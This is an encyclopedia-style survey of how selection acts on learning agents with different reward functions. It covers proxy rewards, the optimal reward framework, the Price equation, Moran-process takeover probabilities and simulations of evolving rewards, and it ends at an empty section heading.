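# Selection among agents with different reward functions: which objectives survive

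## What does it mean for selection to act on objectives?

In artificial intelligence and economics, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents improve by trial and error, every agent has a reward function, a rule that scores its experience, and the agent tries to learn behaviour that maximises this score. Agents in the same world can have different reward functions. One might earn reward for food, another for reaching new places, and another for staying near its own kind. If some agents leave more copies than others, and each copy inherits the reward function of its original, the mix of reward functions in the population will change over generations as some spread and others disappear.

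Several fields have studied this process separately. Biologists ask why animals find some things pleasant and others painful. Economists build models in which preferences evolve, and researchers in artificial life let simulated creatures breed and record which drives persist. The same question now comes up about AI systems, which may face selection from people who decide what to copy or from an open environment where some systems spread better than others.

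An agent's policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation the agent can observe. The reward function determines how actions are scored, and learning shifts the policy towards actions that have scored well. An agent's objective is what its choices aim at, and in a learning agent it usually comes from the reward function.

Fitness is the expected number of copies that an agent, or a type of agent, leaves in the next generation. Inheritance means that copies resemble their originals in the trait under study, and mutation is any change introduced during copying. A lineage is a line of copies with the same objective or policy, apart from mutations. For selection to change a trait, agents must differ in it, the differences must correlate with fitness (a selection pressure), and copies must inherit the trait. These conditions don't require genes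 or bodies. A program that an engineer copies and occasionally edits meets them as well as a bacterium does, provided that the edits affect how often people copy it.

### Learning inside selection

A population of learning agents changes in two ways at once, which *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) describes as an inner and an outer loop. In the faster inner loop, an agent learns to maximise an innate reward function over its lifetime. At each time step it observes the state of the world and picks an action, which brings a reward and a new state. The agent adjusts its policy to raise the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. In the slower outer loop, selection and mutation determine which reward functions the next generation starts with, along with other inherited traits such as the initial weights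 of its neural networks.

One loop is driven by reward and the other by the number of copies an agent leaves. Abrantes and colleagues call a reward function *aligned* with evolution when maximising the reward leads the agent to maximise its fitness. Selection can push reward functions towards alignment over many generations, but which reward functions are aligned can change. Every agent's environment includes the other agents, and as those change, behaviour that used to leave many copies may come to leave few. When the whole population evolves, Abrantes and colleagues see no clear fixed point at which reward functions would settle.

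How much the learning and selection loops each contribute depends on how long agents live. Mintz and Fu (2024), in *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, simulated agents that learn while a selection process replaces them. The agents play a public goods game, in which each either gives up one unit of payoff towards a common return or gives nothing, and all share the return equally. At every step, each agent has a fixed chance of dying and being replaced by the offspring of another agent, and agents with higher average payoffs are more likely to be the parent. If the chance of dying is 1 in 1,000, an agent has on average 1,000 steps in which to learn. Learning therefore does most of the adjusting when the death rate is low, and selection does when it is high. Mintz and Fu also note that learning in a single agent is mathematically equivalent to a kind of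 selection among that agent's available strategies, so the two loops amount to selection at two levels.

They study the evolution of exploration, meaning how readily an agent tries actions other than the one that currently looks best. Selection raised the level of exploration in some games, lowered it in others, and drew it to a middle value in the rest. Exploration is one of many traits besides the reward function that an outer loop can act on. This case is easy in one respect, because the agents learn from the same payoff that sets their fitness. The difficulties in the rest of the subject arise when agents have different rewards, and when those rewards differ from whatever determines which agents leave copies.

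In either case, only behaviour and its results enter the outer loop. A reward function shapes what an agent learns, the resulting policy shapes what it does, and what it does affects how many copies it leaves. Suppose one creature earns reward for sweetness and another for calories, in a world where all sweet things, and only sweet things, are nourishing. They eat the same meals and leave the same number of copies, so selection cannot separate them until they encounter something sweet that isn't nourishing. The effect of a reward function also depends on the learner, since a reward for calories doesn't help an agent that learns so slowly that it starves first. A reward function therefore has a fitness only relative to a particular learner, world and set of rivals.

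### Three things that "successful" can mean

When people ask whether selection favours successful objectives, they may mean any of three things by "successful". An objective may be *attained*, meaning that the agent achieves what its reward function rewards. It may be *copied*, meaning that agents with the objective leave many descendants who share it. And it may be *good* by someone's standard, such as the designer's or that of the people the agent affects.

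An agent can fully attain its objective and leave no copies, and an objective can spread without serving its designer's purpose. In an invented example, creatures in a simulated pasture must eat to live, and they split in two once they have stored enough energy. A programmer gives one creature a point of reward for every step on which it stands still. It learns to do this almost at once and collects the maximum reward until it starves, leaving no descendants. Its neighbour earns a point for each mouthful, with no upper limit. The neighbour never gets near the amount it could in principle have eaten, but it leaves a dozen descendants. If the programmer built the pasture to find out how grazers can live without stripping the grass, the neighbour's objective is bad by her standard, however well it spreads.

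Attainment is weak evidence about the other two properties because it is easy to arrange. If a reward function gives one point per step whatever happens, every agent succeeds perfectly. Raw reward totals are also unhelpful for comparing agents, since multiplying all of an agent's rewards by ten changes its total but not its best policy. The share of achievable reward that an agent collects would be a fairer measure, though it still favors objectives that are easy to satisfy.

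### Is "selection favours the successful" a tautology?

Any claim of this form faces an old objection to Darwin's theory. Herbert Spencer expressed the theory's main idea as the survival of the fittest among competing organisms. If "fittest" just means "leaving the most offspring", Spencer's phrase means only that the organisms that leave the most offspring leave the most offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* article recounts that opponents have raised this objection ever since, and that biologists have often helped them by defining fitness this way. Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that scientific theories must be falsifiable, at first classed natural selection as unfalsifiable pseudoscience. He later accepted it as a respectable organising principle for biology, but still considered it untestable.

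The usual reply is that fitness is a disposition. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and an organism can be disposed to leave many offspring yet die childless through bad luck. On this view, the fitter of two types will *probably* leave more offspring but may not, and fitness explains the outcome as fragility explains a breakage. Defining fitness as the *expected* number of copies follows the same idea. The details are difficult, since two types with the same average number of offspring can fare very differently if one type's number varies more, but the encyclopedia reports that philosophers of biology widely agree on the general approach.

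It gives the phrase some content, but not much. Suppose that past counts of offspring put the fitnesses of two types at 7 to 3, but the two leave equal numbers of offspring in the next generation. Chance may have intervened, or the 7 to 3 estimate may have been wrong. More counts of past offspring cannot settle the matter, because chance may have produced those counts too. The encyclopedia article argues that we need some way to assess fitness other than counting offspring. It calls this *ecological* fitness, meaning how well an organism's traits solve the problems its environment presents. The article acknowledges that the notion is vague and that nobody can list all the problems or measure how well an organism solves them.

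Researchers can run a simulation a thousand times from the same starting population to average out the effects of chance, which field biologists cannot do. The results show which type tends to leave more copies. But testing whether successful objectives spread would also require a measure of success that is independent of spreading.

The claim about objectives is therefore informative only if someone measures success independently of survival. If "successful" means "copied", the claim is true by definition. If it means "attained", anyone with access to the agents' reward functions can check the claim, and it is false in the pasture. If it means "good by the designer's standard", the claim's truth depends on how that standard relates to which agents leave copies, and this will differ between systems.

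### How fast a fitter type spreads

Given the fitness of each type, the arithmetic of selection is short. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, states the basic rule. If a type makes up a share q of the population and has fitness w, and the average fitness of the population is w̄, then its share in the next generation is

q′ = q × w / w̄

A type's share grows when its fitness is above average and shrinks when it is below. Only relative fitness matters, so the shares would change in the same way if every agent left twice as many copies.

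Suppose one type has fitness 1.2, everyone else has fitness 1.0, and the fitter type starts at 1 per cent of the population. Average fitness is then 0.01 × 1.2 + 0.99 × 1.0 = 1.002, and the fitter type's share after one generation is 0.01 × 1.2 / 1.002, or just under 1.2 per cent. The ratio of the fitter type to the rest grows by a factor of exactly 1.2 each generation. It starts at 1 to 99 and must reach 1 to 1 for the fitter type to make up half the population, so the number of generations t must satisfy 1.2^t = 99, which gives t ≈ 25.

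| Generation | Share of the fitter type |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 5.9% |
| 20 | 27.9% |
| 25 | 49.1% |
| 30 | 70.6% |
| 50 | 98.9% |

An observer would hardly notice any change in the first ten generations. Small advantages are also enough if the process runs for long enough. A type with fitness 1.01 needs about 460 generations to make the same rise from 1 per cent to half.

The rule follows the share of a type. Often the interest lies in the average of some property that agents have in different degrees, and for this biologists use an equation due to George Price. In the notation that Frank uses, with z for the property and Δz for the difference between descendants and their ancestors,

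change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Frank attributes the first term to selection. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness with the property, which is positive when agents with more of the property tend to leave more copies. The second term is the average change in the property from ancestor to descendant, whether from mutation or any other cause, with fitter ancestors given more weight.

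For the same two types, let z be 1 for agents of the fitter type and 0 for the others, so that the average of z is the fitter type's share. If the two types start with equal shares, average fitness is 1.1. The covariance is the average of w × z, which is 0.6, minus the product of the two averages, which is 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55. Dividing the difference, 0.05, by the average fitness of 1.1 gives 0.045, so the fitter type's share rises from 50 to 54.5 per cent, the same result as under the simpler rule. When the fitter type stood at 1 per cent, the same advantage raised its share by only 0.2 of a percentage point, because there is little variation to select on when nearly all agents are alike.

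If copying is imperfect and 5 per cent of the fitter type's offspring come out as the ordinary type, the second term takes away 2.7 points, and the share reaches 51.8 per cent instead of 54.5. If the losses continue at this rate and no ordinary agent mutates back, the fitter type levels off at 70 per cent. If one in six of its offspring reverts, the losses cancel its advantage and it dies out. An objective can therefore disappear because it is copied unreliably, even though its agents are fitter than all the others.

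The variable z can also stand for attainment, the share of the achievable reward that an agent collects, instead of a type. Suppose that half the creatures in the pasture stand still, with attainment 1.0 and fitness 0, while the other half graze, with attainment 0.6 and fitness 2. Average attainment starts at 0.8, and average fitness is 1. The covariance of fitness and attainment is −0.2, so average attainment falls to 0.6 in one generation. Selection has made this population worse at achieving its own objectives.

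Price's equation has also been called a tautology. Frank quotes the biologist Martin Nowak and his co-author Roger Highfield, who call it "the mathematical equivalent of a tautology", and Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues, who liken it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice always to score one more goal than the opponent. Frank answers that he had used the phrase "mathematical tautology" first, and meant no insult by it. The equation is an identity that holds for any two populations with a mapping from ancestors to descendants, and it is useful because it separates selection from everything else. Frank seems right about the logic, but the critics' warning matters to anyone who studies objectives. The equation predicts nothing until someone supplies the fitnesses, and they have to be supplied again each generation when fitness depends on who else is in the population. A positive covariance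 between a property and fitness also doesn't show that the property caused the higher fitness. If the agents that enjoy exploring also happen to have inherited a faster learning algorithm, the taste for exploration will spread, though it may have contributed nothing to their success.

### Most better objectives disappear early

The calculations so far treat expected copies as though they always arrived. In a finite population they do not, and the standard way to study this is the Moran process, which Pecho, Tkadlec and Nowak (2025), in *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process*, describe as follows. The population has a fixed size N. At each step the process picks one individual as a parent, with a probability proportional to its reproductive rate, and the parent's copy displaces another individual picked at random. The steps repeat until only one type remains. If a single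 newcomer has reproductive rate r and all the others have rate 1, the newcomer's type takes over the whole population with probability

(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

and a neutral newcomer, with r = 1, does so with probability 1/N.

In a population of 100, a newcomer with a 10 per cent advantage has r = 1.1. The numerator is 0.091 and the denominator is almost exactly 1, so the probability that its type takes over is about 0.09. For a neutral newcomer, the probability is 0.01. The advantage makes takeover about nine times as likely, but the better type still dies out about ten times out of eleven.

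The reason lies in the first few steps. Each time the number of copies changes, it rises with probability r/(1 + r), here 0.52, and falls with probability 0.48. A type with a single copy goes extinct if the first change is a fall. A type that gets through this stage is safer, and with ten copies it has a 61 per cent chance of taking over. The earlier example therefore needs a correction. One per cent of 100 agents is one agent, and even with a 20 per cent advantage its type takes over only about one time in six. The steady climb to half the population in 25 generations applies to large populations, where 1 per cent means thousands of copies.

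Objectives that bring no advantage can also take over by chance. Suppose that mutation produces ten neutral objectives for every one that brings a 10 per cent advantage. In a population of 100 agents, each neutral objective has a probability of 0.01 of taking over, so one of the ten takes over slightly more often than the better objective does (0.10 against 0.09). Finding that every agent in such a population has a certain objective is therefore weak evidence that the objective was ever an advantage. The evidence is much stronger in larger populations. With 10,000 agents, the better objective's chance is still 0.09, while a neutral objective's falls to 0.0001.

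Even without luck, the type that takes over need not be the one that reproduces fastest. Pecho and colleagues describe "replacers", whose offspring always displace a member of another type as long as one is left. A lone replacer with no advantage in reproductive rate has a probability of about 0.08 of taking over a population of 100, nearly as high as that of an ordinary type that reproduces 10 per cent faster. Once established, replacers are very hard to dislodge. In large populations with rare mutations, they predominate in the long run even when they reproduce at little more than 37 per cent of their rivals' rate.

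## Do agents selected for success come to pursue success itself?

Selection favours agents that leave many copies, but evidence from animals suggests that the reward function that spreads best is not a reward for leaving copies. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, recount that under some conditions hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and that monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Children explore very soon after birth, before they can have learned that exploring leads to food. These tastes seem to be inborn, and they probably evolved because they helped animals to reproduce.

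Such an animal aims at things that have tended to lead to reproduction, which serve as proxies for it, rather than at reproduction itself. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) formally defined this idea and tested whether a learner can leave more copies of itself when rewarded for a proxy than when rewarded for fitness.

### The optimal reward framework

The framework starts with an agent A, meaning a learning algorithm with everything fixed except its reward function. R is the set of reward functions that A could be born with, and P is a probability distribution over the environments it could be born into. A fitness function F takes the full history of a life, written h, and returns a number, such as a count of offspring. The history depends on the reward function, because the agent learns from its rewards while it acts. The optimal reward function is the member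 of R whose learner has the highest expected fitness:

r* = arg max over r in R of E[ F(h) ]

The expectation averages over environments drawn from P and over chance events within each life. The agent never needs access to F, because only the outer loop uses it.

R must also contain a *fitness-based* reward, whose total over a lifetime equals F. If fitness is the number of children, this reward could be one point at each birth and nothing otherwise. The optimal reward is by definition the best member of R, so it can never do worse than the fitness-based one. Experiments are needed to show how large the difference can be and what the better rewards look like.

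The definition also doesn't specify how to find r*. Singh and his co-authors listed thousands of reward functions, gave each to a fresh learner, and recorded its average fitness, rather than simulating a breeding population. Each learner lived alone, so an objective couldn't benefit from being visible to rivals. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) departs from this single-agent approach.

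### Thirst, boxes and worms

In the 2009 experiments, an agent moves around a grid of 36 squares with a few walls. It uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of future reward for every action in every situation and corrects it after each step. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one.

In the Hungry-Thirsty world, one corner has food and another has water. The corners differ from life to life but stay the same within a life. Each step on which the agent is not hungry adds one to its fitness, and a meal prevents hunger for a single step. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. Each one assigned a value to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and the best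 was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

This agent dislikes thirst, although thirst doesn't enter the fitness function. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst in a hungry agent, and fitness peaked when the penalty was 0.04, the difference between the two values in the top row. Some reward functions rewarded not being thirsty so strongly that their agents drank a great deal and ate too little, which earned them plenty of reward but left them with low fitness.

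Even among fitness-based rewards, the exact numbers mattered. A reward of zero for hunger and a positive reward for eating did very badly, while a version with a small negative reward for hunger did much better. This is probably because the agent's estimates start near zero. With a small penalty for hunger, every action the agent has tried soon looks worse than the ones it hasn't, so it explores.

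In the Boxes world, food sits in two closed boxes. The agent must open a box and eat on the very next step, before the food escapes, and an open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. Singh and colleagues evaluated 54,000 reward functions in this world. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did during those steps could add to its fitness. The best reward function gave 0.3 or 0.5 for eating, −0.01 for being hungry while a box was half open, and −0.05 for being hungry otherwise. A hungry agent could reduce its penalty by opening a box, and it spent the first half of its life doing so. When the food arrived, it already knew the way to both boxes and ate at nearly its full rate. Agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes leads to food.

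The third experiment, which Singh and colleagues added in 2010, produced the widest gap. Three dead-end corridors each have a spot where a worm can appear. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the agent can see it only from the same square. The agent builds a model of its world and plans with it, but the model treats the current observation as all there is to know. It cannot represent the fact that the agent has just checked a corridor and found it empty. The candidate rewards had the form

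r = β₁ × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. The second term is larger for actions that the agent hasn't taken recently. The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for the second term. Over lives of 10,000 steps, agents with these weights ate 409 worms on average, and agents that moved at random ate 61. Agents that wanted only worms ate 1.1. Their faulty model predicted food where they had found it before, and they got stuck.

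These results show that a proxy can beat the fitness-based reward by a factor of several hundred, but they give little evidence of how often this happens. The worlds are tiny, and the researchers chose the features that a reward could depend on with some idea of what would help. They also set the rate at which boxes close so that an agent would do better by running between the two boxes than by waiting at one.

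### Evolving reward programs

Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the fixed list of candidates with genetic programming, a method that evolves computer programs by selecting and varying those that score well. Each program computed a reward, and its score was the fitness of agents that learned from it in the Hungry-Thirsty world. Programs that took hunger and thirst as inputs did better than the best of the 3,240 listed rewards, because evolution could find values between the ones on the list. Adding the agent's position as an input improved results slightly more. Niekum then added up to four inputs of random numbers, which slowed the search relatively little.

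In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010), Niekum, Barto and Spector say that searching for reward functions should be especially useful when agents face a range of environments, when the environment changes, and when agents' lives are short. W. Langdon, who catalogued the paper in a bibliography of genetic programming, remarks that the gains were statistically significant but seemed slight when the environment stayed the same. They were larger when it changed or when agents died young. The method is still in use. *Evolutionary Algorithms in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a master's thesis at Brno University of Technology, uses it because complex tasks are hard to turn into a formula.

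### Why an early step can be the better target

A made-up example shows why short lives and rare outcomes favour proxies. A creature in the pasture lives for 100 days and visits one of ten plants each day. One plant has an edible root that regrows overnight, and each root gives the creature a 1 in 20 chance of producing an offspring. The creature picks plants at random until a visit brings a reward, then returns to that plant every day.

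Suppose first that roots are rewarding. The creature finds the right plant after ten days on average and spends about 91 of its 100 days there, counting lucky visits before it settles. It leaves 91/20, or about 4.6, offspring.

Now suppose that only offspring are rewarding. A random visit leads to an offspring with probability 1/10 × 1/20 = 1/200. The chance that 100 days pass without a single reward is (199/200)^100, which is 0.61, so six in ten of these creatures learn nothing and die childless. The average across all of them is about 1.5 offspring, less than a third of the average for creatures that want roots.

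A longer life nearly removes the difference. Over 10,000 days the root-seeker leaves 499.6 offspring on average and the offspring-seeker 491.0, a gap of less than 2 per cent. Even with that gap, root-seekers in a large population would grow from 1 per cent to half in about 270 generations. The gap would disappear if the creature were born knowing that offspring come only from roots, because it would then stay at the right plant after the first root, whichever of the two rewards it had.

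### Limited agents

*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) generalises this. Sorg replaces evolution with a designer who wants to maximise a score and must choose a reward function for an agent with limited computing power. He calls an agent *bounded* if such limits stop it from maximising its expected reward. For an unbounded agent, no reward function does better than the designer's score itself. A bounded agent may achieve a higher score with a different reward that makes up for its particular weakness.

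Sorg tested this with a version of the worm world in which the agent can see the worm but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. The worm can be up to eight steps away. An agent that looks three steps ahead often finds no worm within range and has no reason to prefer one action over another. An added reward for actions it hasn't taken recently makes it search methodically. When the agent looked eight or more steps ahead, a reward for worms alone worked as well as any other Sorg found. At a planning depth of zero, the reward made no difference, because an agent that doesn't plan acts at random. A proxy reward helped most at depths between these two extremes.

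Other experiments gave the agent a faulty model instead of a short horizon. The Dark Room has a central room where the agent's sensor cannot tell two squares apart, so an agent with the ordinary reward keeps walking in and coming out on the same side. In Windy World, a fan pushes the agent away from the worm in a way its model cannot represent. The best rewards for both worlds included a penalty for places where the model's predictions had recently been wrong, and agents with these rewards took a longer but predictable route.

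| Worms eaten per 1,000 steps | Random actions | Reward for worms only | Best reward found | Reference agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridors with hidden worms | 6.0 | 0.01 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Dark Room | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Windy World | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

In the corridors, the reference agent keeps track of which ends it has already checked. In the other two worlds, the reference agent is the best possible agent that avoids the troublesome spot. A well-chosen reward almost made up for a bad model in those two worlds, but in the corridors it recovered only about two thirds of what an agent with memory would have achieved.

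A proxy can even reverse the designer's preferences. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait world, eating a worm adds 0.04 to the designer's score and eating a fish adds 1. Fishing is hard to learn because the agent must fetch a worm and carry it across the grid without eating it, and learning this takes about 12,000 steps. An agent that lived between 12,000 and 25,000 steps could learn to fish but would have too little time left to benefit. The best reward for lives of this length made worms very attractive and fish very unpleasant. From 26,000 steps onwards, the best reward made fish attractive and worms unpleasant. An observer who inferred the designer's values from the shorter-lived agents would conclude that the designer preferred worms to fish, even though those agents earned the designer a higher score than any others Sorg tried at that lifespan.

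### When the gap closes

Singh and colleagues give the conditions under which a simple fitness-based reward would lead an agent to the policy with the highest fitness. The agent must live long enough, the environment must stay the same, and the learning algorithm and the agent's way of representing its situation must guarantee that learning converges. They add that even these conditions may not be enough, because fitness depends on the agent's whole life, including the time before it has learned. A reward that speeds up learning can therefore produce higher fitness even if all the agents eventually learn the same policy.

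They also quote a parallel argument from the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. If people fully understood the causal and statistical structure of the world, evolution would favour a desire to maximise the number of their descendants over desires for food and sex. People lack that understanding, so evolution favours intermediate desires instead. Samuelson and Swinkels apply this to the fear of snakes, an example Sorg takes up. Many people remain afraid of a snake after hearing that it is harmless. Since people are bad at telling snakes apart and a mistake can be fatal, a general fear is safer than trusting their own judgement.

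On this account, better learners and planners need proxies less, but selection wouldn't necessarily make them all pursue fitness. Certain additions to a reward function, known as potential-based shaping rewards, don't change the optimal policy. Among agents that find the optimal policy at once, selection therefore wouldn't favor those without such additions. The pressure towards proxies would disappear without necessarily being replaced by pressure to want fitness.

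### Rewarding fitness directly

Abrantes and colleagues took the opposite approach and tried to design a reward that stays aligned with fitness, so that learning could do what evolution does. They treat the gene as the unit that matters and the agent as only its carrier. Evolution favours helping relatives to the degree that they carry the same genes. Earlier work on cooperating learners put agents into teams whose members cooperate fully with each other and not at all with outsiders. Abrantes and colleagues replaced the team with a family and based their reward on cooperation that varies with kinship. In two simple environments modelled on nature, agents trained with this reward were better at surviving and reproducing their genes than agents from a leading evolutionary algorithm.

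The method assumes that someone outside the world supplies the reward. The paper calls this reward "given by God", so it is possible only in a simulation. An animal has no sensor that counts the copies of its genes. Abrantes and colleagues claim only that their reward is aligned with fitness, and say it isn't guaranteed to be the best reward for the purpose. The agents rewarded only for worms did worse than chance, even though their reward agreed perfectly with their fitness, so the learner must also be good enough to use such a reward. The method's advantage over an evolutionary algorithm doesn't settle whether a well-chosen proxy would have done better still.

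A fitness-aligned reward does have one clear attraction, which is that it remains correct when the world changes.

### What happens when the world changes

The optimal reward is optimal for a particular distribution of environments, and it may stop being optimal if the environments change. Suppose a blight strikes the pasture. Roots still grow and taste good, but they no longer lead to offspring. Berries on another of the ten plants now do, with the same 1 in 20 chance. The root-seeker still settles at the root plant. It visits the berries about once in its life, by accident, and leaves 0.05 offspring on average. The offspring-seeker still leaves 1.5 on average.

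Selection now strongly favours offspring-seekers, if any are left. But selection that makes a proxy common also removes the alternatives to it. Before the blight, root-seekers left about three times as many offspring as offspring-seekers did. Ten generations at that rate would have taken offspring-seekers from half the population to about 1 in 90,000. In a population of a few thousand, they would almost certainly have died out, and recovery would have to wait for a mutation.

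Some proxies remain useful when the environment changes. Sorg gave agents in Windy World the reward he had found for the Dark Room, and they ate 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps, nearly as many as with Windy World's own best reward and more than twice as many as with a reward for worms alone. The Dark Room reward penalised the agent's prediction errors, and the agent had the same kind of faulty model in both worlds. A reward for opening boxes, by contrast, is useful only while boxes contain food. Proxies that make up for a lasting weakness of the agent will probably survive more changes than proxies tied to some feature of the environment, though Sorg describes his test as small and preliminary.

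Recurring changes are also easier to handle than new ones. In the Boxes world, food appeared halfway through every life, so the search could find a reward that prepared agents for it. If no ancestor has met a blight, there has been no selection for rewards that prepare agents for one.

More recent work treats continual change as the normal case. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* combines reinforcement learners with a simplified evolutionary process to imitate how living things adapt to such change. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, treat the framework of Singh and colleagues as an existing account of where rewards come from, and suggest that it could also apply within a single life. They draw on theories in which patterns of brain activity copy themselves, vary and compete, and propose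 that some of these patterns could act as reward functions. Such an agent could drop a failing proxy without waiting for the next generation. Hamidi and Deacon acknowledge that these brain mechanisms remain hypothetical. The proposal also requires a criterion inside the agent for which reward functions get copied, and that criterion would itself be a proxy for fitness.

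## Which rewards survive when agents live, breed and die in a shared world?

Singh and colleagues placed each learner alone in a world and calculated its fitness from a formula. When many agents live and breed in a shared world, researchers don't need a formula. An agent that finds food lives longer and leaves more offspring, so its reward function spreads. Abrantes and colleagues call such a world open-ended. It has no set end, its agents compete for a limited resource, and fitness emerges from surviving and replicating. Researchers still choose how much energy a meal provides and how quickly agents starve, but unlike engineers who breed reward functions for a task, they don't score the agents or pick the parents.

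### Goals that agents inherit

Ackley and Littman, in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992), asked whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. Their world is a grid with plants to eat, walls, carnivores, and trees that give shelter. Each agent has two small neural networks. The evaluation network takes what the agent senses and outputs a single number for how good its situation is. Its weights are inherited and stay fixed for life, so they are in effect innate goals. The action network takes the same input and outputs a move. Its weights are also inherited, but learning changes them. The agent becomes more likely to repeat a move in similar situations if the evaluation rises afterward, and less likely if it falls.

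Nothing in the design ensures that the evaluation network gives high scores to useful things. An agent could inherit a network that gives a high score to the sight of a carnivore. It would then learn to approach carnivores and would probably die before passing the network on.

Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together were more successful than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) point out that Ackley and Littman published no statistical tests, code or learning rates. They therefore rebuilt Ackley and Littman's world and ran 4,000 trials with each kind of agent. A trial ended when the last agent died or after 2,000 steps.

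| Agents | Mean survival of the population (steps) | Trials that reached 2,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 8.7% |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | 3.3% |
| Random walk | 864 | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2.3% |

Combining learning and evolution again worked best, but it beat learning alone by only 6 per cent, and evolution alone did worse than walking at random. The limit of 2,000 steps may have allowed too few generations for selection to work. The type of learner also mattered a lot. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules, agents that learned but inherited nothing lasted 1,149 steps, longer than neural agents with both learning and evolution.

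These figures measure how long whole populations last, so they are weak evidence about which goals outcompete others within a population. That competition is easier to study with reward functions that people can read.

### Rewards for food and movement

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, gave their agents a reward function with only two weights. The agents are discs in a walled rectangle. They move by pushing with a motor on each side and eat food by touching it with their front. At every step, an agent earns

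r = w_food × (items eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (size of the motor output)

Agents can move at every step but eat only about once in 1,000 steps, and the factor of 0.01 compensates for this difference. Kanagawa and Doya expected w_food to become positive, like the pleasure of eating. They expected w_act to become negative, like fatigue, because movement uses energy.

A newborn inherits its parent's two weights, each with a random mutation that is usually small but occasionally large. It also takes 40 per cent of the parent's energy and appears nearby. It inherits nothing the parent learned. Its policy starts as a neural network with random weights, which a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates every 1,024 steps. A meal adds one unit of energy, while moving and staying alive use it up. At each step, the chance of producing a child rises with the agent's energy, while the chance of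 dying rises as energy falls and as the agent ages. Reward does not directly affect either chance.

Kanagawa and Doya ran each version of the world five times, with different random seeds. Each run began with 50 agents whose weights were close to zero and lasted about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations. About 130 to 150 agents were alive at a time.

| World | Average lifetime (steps) | Meals per 1,000 steps | Weight for food | Weight for movement |
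| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 6,310 | 1.0 | Positive in all five runs, mostly above 4 | Strongly positive in two runs, slightly negative in three |
| Larger area, same food supply | 5,718 | 0.8 | Positive | Either sign, slightly lower than baseline |
| Smaller area, same food supply | 120,668 | 4.5 | Slightly positive | No clear trend |
| Food clustered in the centre | 74,318 | 3.9 | Hardly changed | Hardly changed |
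| Food cluster that moves between corners | 6,794 | 1.0 | Similar to baseline | Mostly negative in all five runs |

A strong reward for movement makes agents waste energy, but Kanagawa and Doya suggest that it helps the young by encouraging them to explore before they have found any food. Proxies had the same advantage over fitness-based rewards in the experiments with lone learners. The average lifetime of 6,310 steps supports their suggestion. Agents update their policy once every 1,024 steps, so one with an average lifetime updates only six times and is still a beginner when it dies. Kanagawa and Doya add that the same reward may harm agents that have already learned to forage.

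The movement weight also affects what an agent mainly aims at. If the two weights are equal and an agent eats once in 1,000 steps, moving at full force earns it at least ten times as much reward as eating does. Such an agent achieves its objective mostly by moving, and it passes that objective on because moving brings it to food.

In the two easy worlds, agents lived more than ten times as long and the weights hardly evolved. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that too much food can stop the evolution of rewards. When almost any behaviour leads to a meal, agents with different reward functions leave similar numbers of offspring, so selection among them is weak.

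Two other versions of the experiment added a second kind of food. In one, it provided only 0.2 units of energy, and in the other it was poisonous and took energy away (0.4 units in one part of the paper, 0.6 in another). The weight for normal food became strongly positive in both versions. The weight for the poor food varied in sign but was mostly negative, which might help agents concentrate on better food. The weight for poison became positive in most runs, and these populations survived even though their agents were rewarded for eating something that harmed them.

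Chance could produce this result even if poison has no hidden benefit. In a population of 140, the Moran formula gives a newcomer with a 1 per cent disadvantage in reproductive rate a 0.33 per cent chance of taking over, compared with 0.71 per cent for a neutral newcomer, so selection prevents only about half of such takeovers. Kanagawa and Doya interpret the result similarly, comparing the less important rewards to personal preferences, which can vary widely while the main reward stays stable.

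Populations can also lose a harmful reward. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, simulated creatures faced a threat to their survival unless they changed their behaviour considerably. The population gave up a behaviour that had at first earned reward but turned out to be harmful, and it responded appropriately to new items in its world. Its reward functions changed without outside intervention. The greater danger may explain why the outcome differed from that in Kanagawa and Doya's world, where a poisonous item took less energy from an agent than one normal meal provided.

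### Predators and prey

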